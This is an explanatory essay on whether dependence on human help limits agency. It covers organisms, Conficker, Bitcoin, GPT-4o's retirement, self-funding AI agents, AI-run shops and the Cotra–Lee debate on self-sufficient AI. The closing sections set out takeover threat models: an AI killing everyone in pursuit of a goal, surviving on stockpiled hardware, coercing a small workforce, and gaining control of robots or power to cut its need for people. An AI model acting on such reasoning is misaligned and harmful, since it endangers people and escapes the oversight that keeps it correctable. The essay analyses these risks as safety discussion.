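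All these figures assume that the electricity stays on. Without it, the service stops at once or when its backup power runs out, however good its self-repair is. People also soon die without food or oxygen. If electricity counts as help, it seems that food and oxygen should too, and then every organism fails the removal test as badly as the shop does.

### Help and ordinary conditions

The test therefore needs to distinguish help from the ordinary conditions in which a system lives. Counting something as ordinary whenever systems of that kind have always had it would be too broad. This rule would make oxygen an ordinary condition for animals, but it would also make engineers an ordinary condition for online shops, which have always had them.

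One could instead draw the line by the kind of help. *Forms of life* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes an organism as a system of different parts that maintain its structure by using energy and other resources from outside. On this view, taking in supplies is ordinary as long as the system does the maintenance, while outside repair, boundary enforcement and copying count as help. This puts food and electricity on the same side of the line, which seems right. But supplies can arrive more or less finished. Sugar is a raw material, a vitamin is a molecule the body can't make, and a transplanted kidney is a complete working part, just as a new disk for a server is both a supply and a repair.

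Krakauer and colleagues suggested a different way to draw the boundary in a preprint, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014). Their procedure is to gradually add parts of the surroundings to the system and check whether the larger system's state better predicts its own future. Adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its movements would improve the predictions a lot, but adding the metabolism of the species it eats probably would not, so food remains part of the environment.

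This procedure would probably count the shop's engineers as part of the system, because knowing what they plan to release on Thursday makes the shop's behavior on Friday much easier to predict. Their repairs would then be self-maintenance and the shop would qualify as an excellent agent, which is an awkward result. The 2020 version also acknowledges that A and A* never fall as a system grows, so they can't fix a precise boundary without some penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule, under which any further addition must make the system worse at predicting itself.

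The artificial pancreas suggests a better criterion: support could count as help if it responds to the condition of the system that receives it. The sun shines on a tree whether or not the tree is wilting, but a gardener waters it when the soil is dry. Similarly, the power station supplies electricity whether or not the shop's program has crashed, while the operators respond to the crash. The main exceptions are kinds of help that follow a fixed routine. A nurse may turn a patient every two hours by the clock, and the kernel protects a process's memory whatever state the process is in.

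Both of the more promising lines separate food, sunlight and electricity from most repairs. The exceptions show that neither line is exact, but it may not need to be, because we can compare two systems fairly by giving both their usual supplies and no other help, provided we state these conditions. Given sugar, a bacterium can live and divide for a long time without help, while the shop's program, given electricity, lasts only until the first fault it can't handle. edbs is right that most organisms persist better without help than most software does. Whether that makes them better agents depends on cases where greater dependence doesn't mean less agency.

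### Living things that depend on others

A human newborn can't feed itself, keep itself warm for long or move away from danger, and it soon dies without an adult's care. But its body heals cuts, fights infections and builds new tissue from milk, so it does most of its own repair. Its crying also prompts much of the help it gets. If dependence on others ruled out agency, newborns could not be agents, however they behaved.

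Permanent dependence doesn't disqualify an agent. An adult who will need an artificial pancreas for life can still run a company or write a novel, and is no less an agent for needing the device. Newborns differ in that they will grow out of their dependence, so they could be called agents in the making. *Integrating Multicellular Systems* mentions a proposal by James Griesemer that the degree of individuality changes during development, which may describe babies well but doesn't cover the adult with the artificial pancreas.

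Maize depends on people to reproduce. Farmers bred it from a wild grass that scattered its own seeds, but maize kernels stay on the cob inside a husk, and few grow into healthy plants unless people remove and sow them. If every farmer stopped work the day after sowing, many of that year's plants would still grow, but maize would probably disappear within a few years. The removal test gives different results because over one summer it tests a plant, and over ten years it tests a species. Needing someone to sow its seeds doesn't make a maize plant less of an agent than a wild grass, just as being unable to breed doesn't make a mule less of an agent than a horse. Likewise, being unable to copy itself doesn't make a program less of an agent.

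*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives only inside the cells of aphids, is a harder case. Aphids are small insects that feed on plant sap. *Buchnera* makes amino acids that the sap lacks, and the aphid supplies most of what the bacterium needs and passes it on to its young. Over millions of years, *Buchnera* has lost many of the genes that other bacteria use to build their outer surface, defend themselves and regulate their other genes. Its host presumably provides some of the material for its boundary, much as the kernel provides a boundary for a process.

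It seems reasonable to call *Buchnera* less of an agent than *E. coli* because it can do less in response to changes around it. *E. coli* can find food and switch from one sugar to another. A bacterium that receives everything it needs has little use for the ability to respond, so dependence and weak agency have the same cause here. The reader who challenged edbs with a bacterium in a uniform environment predicted that this kind of ability would be lost. Dependence is then evidence of weak agency, but a well-supported system that still responded flexibly would show that the two are different.

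Viruses depend on others even more. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a virus can't make proteins without a cell's machinery, and that its genes encode only a small share of the proteins needed to make new viruses. The host therefore encodes most of the parts that are active during an infection. Yet viruses multiply, adapt and keep an identity distinct from their hosts. Krakauer and colleagues call them "chimerical individuals", made of parts from different sources.

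By the removal test, a virus particle outside a cell may stay intact for some time without help, as a file on a disk can, but it loses all its activity. If anything here is an agent, the infected cell is a better candidate than the particle, so in this case dependence changes where one should draw the agent's boundary. The same is true of a language model's weights, which do nothing until someone runs them.

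### Companies and their employees

If all of a company's employees left and nobody replaced them, the company would stop doing anything. This shows little about its agency, because the employees are parts of the company as well as its maintainers, so losing them is more like an animal losing its cells than losing its doctor.

A company can depend completely on people without depending on any one person. It hires replacements and pays them with money that earlier employees earned for it. This is a form of self-maintenance, although people carry out every step. Being able to replace employees makes a company more robust than a founder who works alone, but the process works imperfectly. In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (2016) notes that few organizations survive for more than a century, and that those that do have needed some luck. People disagree about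 whether companies are agents, but dependence on staff is a weak reason to deny that they are.

The online shop's program belongs to a company like this, which uses its income to pay for the program's repairs. The program adds to that income by taking orders, so it contributes to its own maintenance, although managers decide whether to spend the money on it.

### A worm that outlived its authors' attention

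Some software persists without anyone wanting it to. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Conficker, a worm that began to spread among Windows computers in 2008, got in by exploiting a flaw in the operating system, guessing weak passwords and copying itself onto USB drives. It turned off security services and blocked access to antivirus companies' websites. It also closed the flaw in the operating system so that other malicious programs couldn't use it.

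The creators of the Conficker worm designed it to fetch new instructions from a changing list of web addresses. Companies and researchers worked together to block or take over many of these addresses, and the creators eventually stopped issuing updates. Security researchers were still finding the worm on computers more than ten years later.

Conficker copied itself and partly enforced its own boundary. It didn't repair its code, so it gradually died out as people replaced the old versions of Windows it could infect. People who didn't know about it or wanted to get rid of it supplied its electricity and hardware. They maintained their computers for their own reasons, and those computers were part of the worm's normal environment, just as a dog is part of a flea's.

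This makes it hard to treat the shop's need for electricity and hardware as a sign of weak agency, since a worm on the same machine would need them too. Persisting without help is also a poor guide to how capable an agent is. Conficker lasted longer without its creators than most online shops would last without their engineers, but it only followed fixed rules for spreading and hiding. It was the better agent by edbs's standard, but barely an agent at all by Foster's, which requires a system to work out its own courses of action. A modern assistant that needs daily maintenance would rank far above Conficker by Foster's standard.

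### Bitcoin's paid helpers

Merkle has remarked that Bitcoin, a digital currency, pays people to keep it alive. Thousands of computers around the world keep copies of its record of payments. Some of their owners, called *miners*, gather new payments into a block and compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The winner adds the block to the record and receives new bitcoins, along with fees from the people who made the payments. The other computers check the block and reject it if it breaks the rules. A damaged copy of the record does little harm because the rest of the network ignores it.

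Under these rules, nobody has to decide each month to keep Bitcoin running. If some miners stop, the program makes the puzzle easier after a while, so the remaining miners can keep up. Bitcoin thus adjusts to a loss of helpers as well as paying them. Nor can anyone close it by shutting down a head office. *Bitcoin, a DAO?* (2026) points out that it has no legal entity and that anyone may take part. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is an organization that runs largely on rules in software.)

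Bitcoin pays for only some of the help it needs. Miners earn rewards for processing payments and protecting the record, but the network pays nothing to the programmers who correct its code. Some of them volunteer, and companies and donors fund others. In March 2013 the network split in two because a new version of the software accepted a block that older versions rejected. Developers persuaded large miners to go back to the older version, and the split ended within hours. Mining rewards had kept both halves of the network running, and developers and miners had to choose which one to keep.

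The payments also work only as long as people want bitcoins. If the price fell to zero, the program would go on issuing rewards, but few people would buy electricity to earn them. Bitcoin can therefore easily survive the loss of any particular helper, but it cannot run without any helpers at all. A removal test would make it look almost independent if it took away one person at a time, but as dependent as any other program if it took away everyone.

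Bitcoin is the best counterexample to the idea that human maintenance makes software a mere tool of its maintainers. Many of the people who keep it running do so because it pays them, and none of them controls it. Bitcoin still fails Foster's test for agency because it follows fixed rules and has no goal that it could pursue in a new way, not because it depends on people. The Kubernetes operator fails for the same reason.

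### GPT-4o and its supporters

Users of GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024, defended it without being paid. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Thousands of users protested, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), and within five days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored the model for paying subscribers. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analyzed nearly 1,500 posts from that week on the social network X. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion* reports that over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion.

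The rescue lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Clubic calculated could be 800,000 people.

Developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI is removing these too. The oldest was due to close on October 23, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) confirms that OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 that day. GPT-4o itself leaves the interface on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

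GPT-4o probably did help bring about its rescue. An update in the spring of 2025 had made it especially warm and agreeable, and many users protested because they had become attached to it. But its warmth was more like the flower's nectar than the newborn's cry, because the model was warm to users whether or not its future was at risk, and none of these accounts describes it changing its behavior to stay in service.

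GPT-4o's supporters also lacked the means to keep it running. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy of Bitcoin's software, but only OpenAI could decide to run GPT-4o, because it kept the weights private. On October 7, 2026, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, but not its training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. If OpenAI agreed, volunteers with enough hardware could run the model themselves, so its survival would no longer depend on one company.

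The case of GPT-4o is a good argument against measuring agency by whether something can persist without help. OpenAI's decisions changed the model's chances of survival several times in six months, but what it could do in a conversation was much the same after its return in August 2025 as it had been the week before.

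## Whether AI systems could last without people

GPT-4o depended on OpenAI because OpenAI held the weights and paid for the computers. An AI system that earned money and rented its own computers wouldn't need a sponsor like this, but it would still need people to run the power grid, make chips and replace broken servers. If AI systems did all of that work too, they wouldn't need people at all. People who say that an AI might "survive on its own" could mean that it would need no sponsor or that it would need no people, which is much harder to achieve.

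### Paying for its own computing

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources. It plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces, without needing people to take part in its operation. They describe four levels of independence:

- Level 1: a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and money, and can end it by withdrawing them.
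- Level 2: the agent earns enough to cover its costs, but it runs with one hosting company, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- Level 3: the agent no longer depends on any one host, because copies of it run elsewhere.
- Level 4: the agent also changes its own strategies, tools and code when conditions change.

Even at level 4, the agent rents computers that other people own, power and repair. In a removal test, losing its developer would barely affect it, but losing everybody would end it, as with Bitcoin.

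Each level adds an ability to the one before, but real systems can acquire these abilities in a different order. The Conficker worm ran on many computers without earning anything, and a coding agent might rewrite its own tools while a company pays all its bills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found that in controlled tests, models are getting better at many of the separate tasks self-replication would involve.

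Level 2 begins when the agent breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C_op is its operating cost over the same period. The five costs cover running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

An agent can earn enough on average to cover its costs and still go bankrupt. Suppose it has $100 in reserve, spends $10 a day, and earns either nothing or $20 each day with equal probability. It breaks even on average, but it has about a 60% chance of running out of money within a year. If it carried on indefinitely, it would be certain to run out. To last, an agent needs an average surplus and enough savings to get through bad weeks.

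Qu and colleagues list four obstacles to self-funding: agents had done badly on realistic paid work, few tests measured both what an agent earns and what it spends, small errors tend to accumulate over long tasks, and agents that modify themselves can lose abilities they already had. In one of the paper's examples, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Some models cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, so that income would just cover one of them. Other agents have made money by issuing their own cryptocurrencies, but most depend on that income alone and could lose it if a platform changed its rules.

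Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-funding is too difficult by saying that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything or all the time. This is reasonable, since software tolerates interruptions well and an agent could stop working when it had no profitable work. But somebody would still have to store it in the meantime, and something would have to restart it.

### What agents can earn from freelance work

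The evidence on paid work has changed a lot since Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They relied on *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduced a test of the same name with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

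*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, led the November 10 ranking with 41.3%, according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* ("AI now completes 41 percent of real freelance jobs", 2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%.

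We can use these scores for a rough test of the break-even condition. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the projects at $144,000, which is an average of $600 each. A few large projects raise the average, and the median is only $200. If clients pay in full for successful work and nothing for the rest, the best agent would earn the following amounts per attempt:

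| Date | Success rate | Income per attempt, $600 project | Income per attempt, $200 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 | $5 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $95 | $32 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $248 | $83 |

In July the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that spent this much every time would need to complete 25% of $600 projects to break even, or 75% of $200 projects. The best agent in July would have lost money on both. With the same spending, the best agent in November would make about $98 per attempt on $600 projects but lose $67 on $200 projects. Actual costs may be lower, because the Center set the limit high enough that most projects would finish before reaching it. The Center also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so an agent might not be limited to small jobs.

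However, these figures leave out much of what a freelancer does. The test gives the agent a project and all the files it needs, so the agent doesn't have to find clients, negotiate with them or wait for payment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

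An agent also needs to know when its work is good enough to send. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its ratings of older models agreed with people's. The judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% of projects, while human judges put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator that didn't show the model. An agent that couldn't recognize this problem would keep sending such work and would soon lose clients, as a freelancer would.

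If thousands of agents could do a $600 project for $150, competition would probably push the price down toward $150. Cheaper and better models help an agent break even, but they also help its competitors.

### AI systems in charge of shops

Running a business is a better test of self-funding than a set of separate projects, because the system has to keep earning for months. The San Francisco startup Andon Labs has tried this with a shop called Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired the staff.

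The shop had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as still losing money fast.

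Luna also has much more support than a self-funding agent would. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, and that the company guarantees the employees' wages.

Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. In its first few weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona lost track of earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text it could process at once.

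These losses are weak evidence about what AI agents could earn online. New businesses often lose money at first, and four months' rent on Andon Market comes to $30,000, which an online business wouldn't have to pay. Luna also started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much less capable than the newest models. But the memory failures are the kind of long-term unreliability that Qu and colleagues listed as an obstacle, and they would affect an online business too.

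Newer models can at least plan a business well. For One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It produced the first issues from the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and wrote a marketing plan. Only sales over the following months could show whether the business covers its costs.

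### AI systems that need nobody

Even a very profitable agent depends on people to keep the power grid running and to accept its money. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, proposed a milestone that excludes such dependence. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the infrastructure they rely on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

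Without people, a population of AI systems would have to repair power stations and data centers, and eventually replace them. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and put up new buildings. Over longer periods it would need new sources of energy and materials, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says AI systems clearly can't do all this today.

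To meet the definition, AI systems need the right abilities, and the machines must also be in place. Suppose AI systems were capable of running every power station, but people still did the physical work. If those people died, the AI systems might not be able to build robots before the power failed. Cotra considers the requirement for machines a useful feature of the milestone, because she expects companies to automate their own work quickly once AI can do it.

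Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need, such as self-repair and a sustainable energy supply, and concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century. But Yamakawa asked chatbots to rate the technologies' difficulty, so the ratings are weak evidence of how hard the engineering would be.

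Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, made a stronger case against short timelines in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never arrive.

Much of Lee's skepticism comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and low profits on deliveries slowed their spread.

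### Robot hands, repairs and know-how

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks this is mostly because the software that controls them isn't good enough. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force not to crush it, but this is much harder for robots than dancing.

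Some recent evidence supports Cotra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims substantial progress on robotics tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the company as saying that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, such as solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. If better software makes existing robots more useful, software was at least part of what limited them. But these are the developer's own claims, and success on such tasks doesn't show that a robot hand could do a technician's job for years.

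Durability is Lee's other main concern. A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it won't be economical, however good its hands are. For a population without people, this would also limit survival, because robots would have to do all the repairs:

Share of work spent on repairs = robot hours per repair / hours worked between breakdowns

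Suppose each robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 20 hours of robot work, including making the spare parts. The robots then spend 20% of their working hours repairing one another. If a repair took more than 100 hours, the number of working robots would fall, however many there were at the start. Today's robots don't face this limit because people repair them.

Lee and Cotra partly agree about how fast production could grow once a good robot exists. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year, a number Cotra mentions, and double their output every year. If no robot wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years, more than 100 million after 14 and more than a billion after 17. Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI civilization would need millions of bodies, which fits her ten-year forecast. Lee has 100 million to a billion in mind and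 allows 10 to 20 years to get there from a working prototype. Their disagreement is therefore partly about the number of robots needed, but more about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know everything they needed to. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies would train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that more intelligent systems could also rediscover it through trial and error.

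The profit motive to automate is strongest for jobs that hold back production. Lee isn't sure that chip factories would run much faster without their workers. Cotra points out that AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make, so anything that helps to build more factories would be profitable. Her argument is weaker for the factories' thousands of minor suppliers, where she relies on the prospect of general-purpose robots that could learn new tasks without special training for each one.

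Cotra also sees a route that wouldn't need humanoid robots. Highly intelligent AI systems might direct research that led to tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. There is little evidence to settle the question, since it depends on what systems far more intelligent than people could discover.

### How many people a nearly automated economy would need

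Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole production process, count the people in it and track how the number changes.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people AI systems could need before they need none. Cotra suggests a milestone in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work, following instructions from AI systems. Lee agrees that AI systems might be able to direct human workers like this a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. But he thinks the work would take far more than a thousand people, probably millions or more.

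His reason is that the remaining work is spread out. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material and its robots can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be at the mine to do the other 1%. The same is true of crawl spaces, telephone poles and forests worldwide. One person can't do 1% of the work at each of a hundred sites, because the sites are too far apart. Automating 99% of the work may therefore remove much less than 99% of the need for people.

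Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialized robots with a few people, because this is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If he is right, AI systems could do nearly all the world's work for a long time and still need people. Lee would take a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor. Cotra would expect self-sufficient AI systems to arrive later if progress in general-purpose robotics stopped.

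### Whether dependence makes AI safe

Some people find this dependence reassuring. If AI systems need people to keep the electricity on, they argue, an AI that killed everyone would also end itself. Cotra similarly writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us."

The argument gives an AI system a reason not to kill everyone if the system understands that it depends on people and needs to keep running to achieve its goals. But a system that depends on people could still kill them all, even though it would eventually stop running as a result. It might have a goal that it could achieve without surviving. For example, if its only goal was to make sure that nobody ever died in a car crash again, killing everyone would achieve that permanently. It could also wrongly believe that it was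 ready to manage without people.

An AI might also not need to be fully self-sufficient before it risked killing everyone. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires a population that can grow indefinitely, but the AI would only need to last until it could build whatever was missing. Some solar panels would still produce electricity, warehouses would hold unused chips, and well-protected servers can run for years without repair. Nobody knows whether this would be enough, but it would depend heavily on how many robots were available and how quickly the AI could make more.

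At most, needing people's labor gives AI systems a reason not to cause human extinction. Cotra notes that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on other people for food, but this has often failed to protect farmers. A ruler who needs farmers has a reason to keep enough of them alive, but not to treat them well or let them choose another ruler.

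People who do essential work have some power over whoever needs it. Yamakawa suggests that humanity could use this power to bargain with AI systems, and might delay their self-sufficiency to keep it, but warns that this could make relations between people and AI more hostile. The power depends on people being able to stop work together. If AI systems need ten million workers but can easily replace any one of them, a single worker who refuses achieves very little. People would also have to be willing to lose the services AI systems provided, which might by then include running hospitals and supplying food.

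The number of workers AI systems would need matters to Cotra because systems that needed tens of millions would have to control a large part of society, while systems that needed only a few hundred could manage with a small group whom they had coerced or who wanted to help. AI systems could therefore become much more dangerous as the number fell, long before it reached zero.

An AI system that pays for its own computing could do harm even while it depended on people for electricity. Qu and colleagues worry that such a system might learn that spam or fraud earned more than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They think good safety training would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out. Courts might also struggle to decide who was responsible if the developer had lost control of the system.

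### Self-improving agents and dangerous tools

edbs's claim that an AI able to improve itself with no human help would be a full agent depends on what counts as help. If help includes electricity, chips and repairs, then an AI that kept improving for many years would indeed have to look after its own hardware. But that is true by definition, and it says nothing about whether such an AI is likely. People who worry about self-improving AI usually have something less demanding in mind, such as an AI that designs and trains its successors in a data center that people maintain. That AI could become far more capable in a year without ever repairing its own boundary.

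edbs also expects that the free energy principle would describe a self-improving AI well. This needs a separate argument. The principle applies only to systems in a steady state, and an AI that kept rewriting itself probably wouldn't be in one. Nor would maintaining a boundary make an AI dangerous by itself, since every harmless bacterium does the same.

edbs is right that mere tools can be very dangerous, as machines much simpler than AI show. A missile can't repair itself, refuel itself or build another missile, and it destroys itself when it hits its target, but nobody thinks it is safe for those reasons. An AI system could therefore fail edbs's test for agency completely and still kill a lot of people, either because someone used it for that purpose or because it pursued a badly chosen goal.

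An AI's dependence on people can still make a difference. People can cut the power to a data center they run, if they notice a problem in time and still control the switch. An AI that tried to take over while it needed people would also have a reason to reduce that need, for example by gaining control of robots or power supplies. Cotra suggests watching for such steps, but doesn't think anyone should wait for a self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place.
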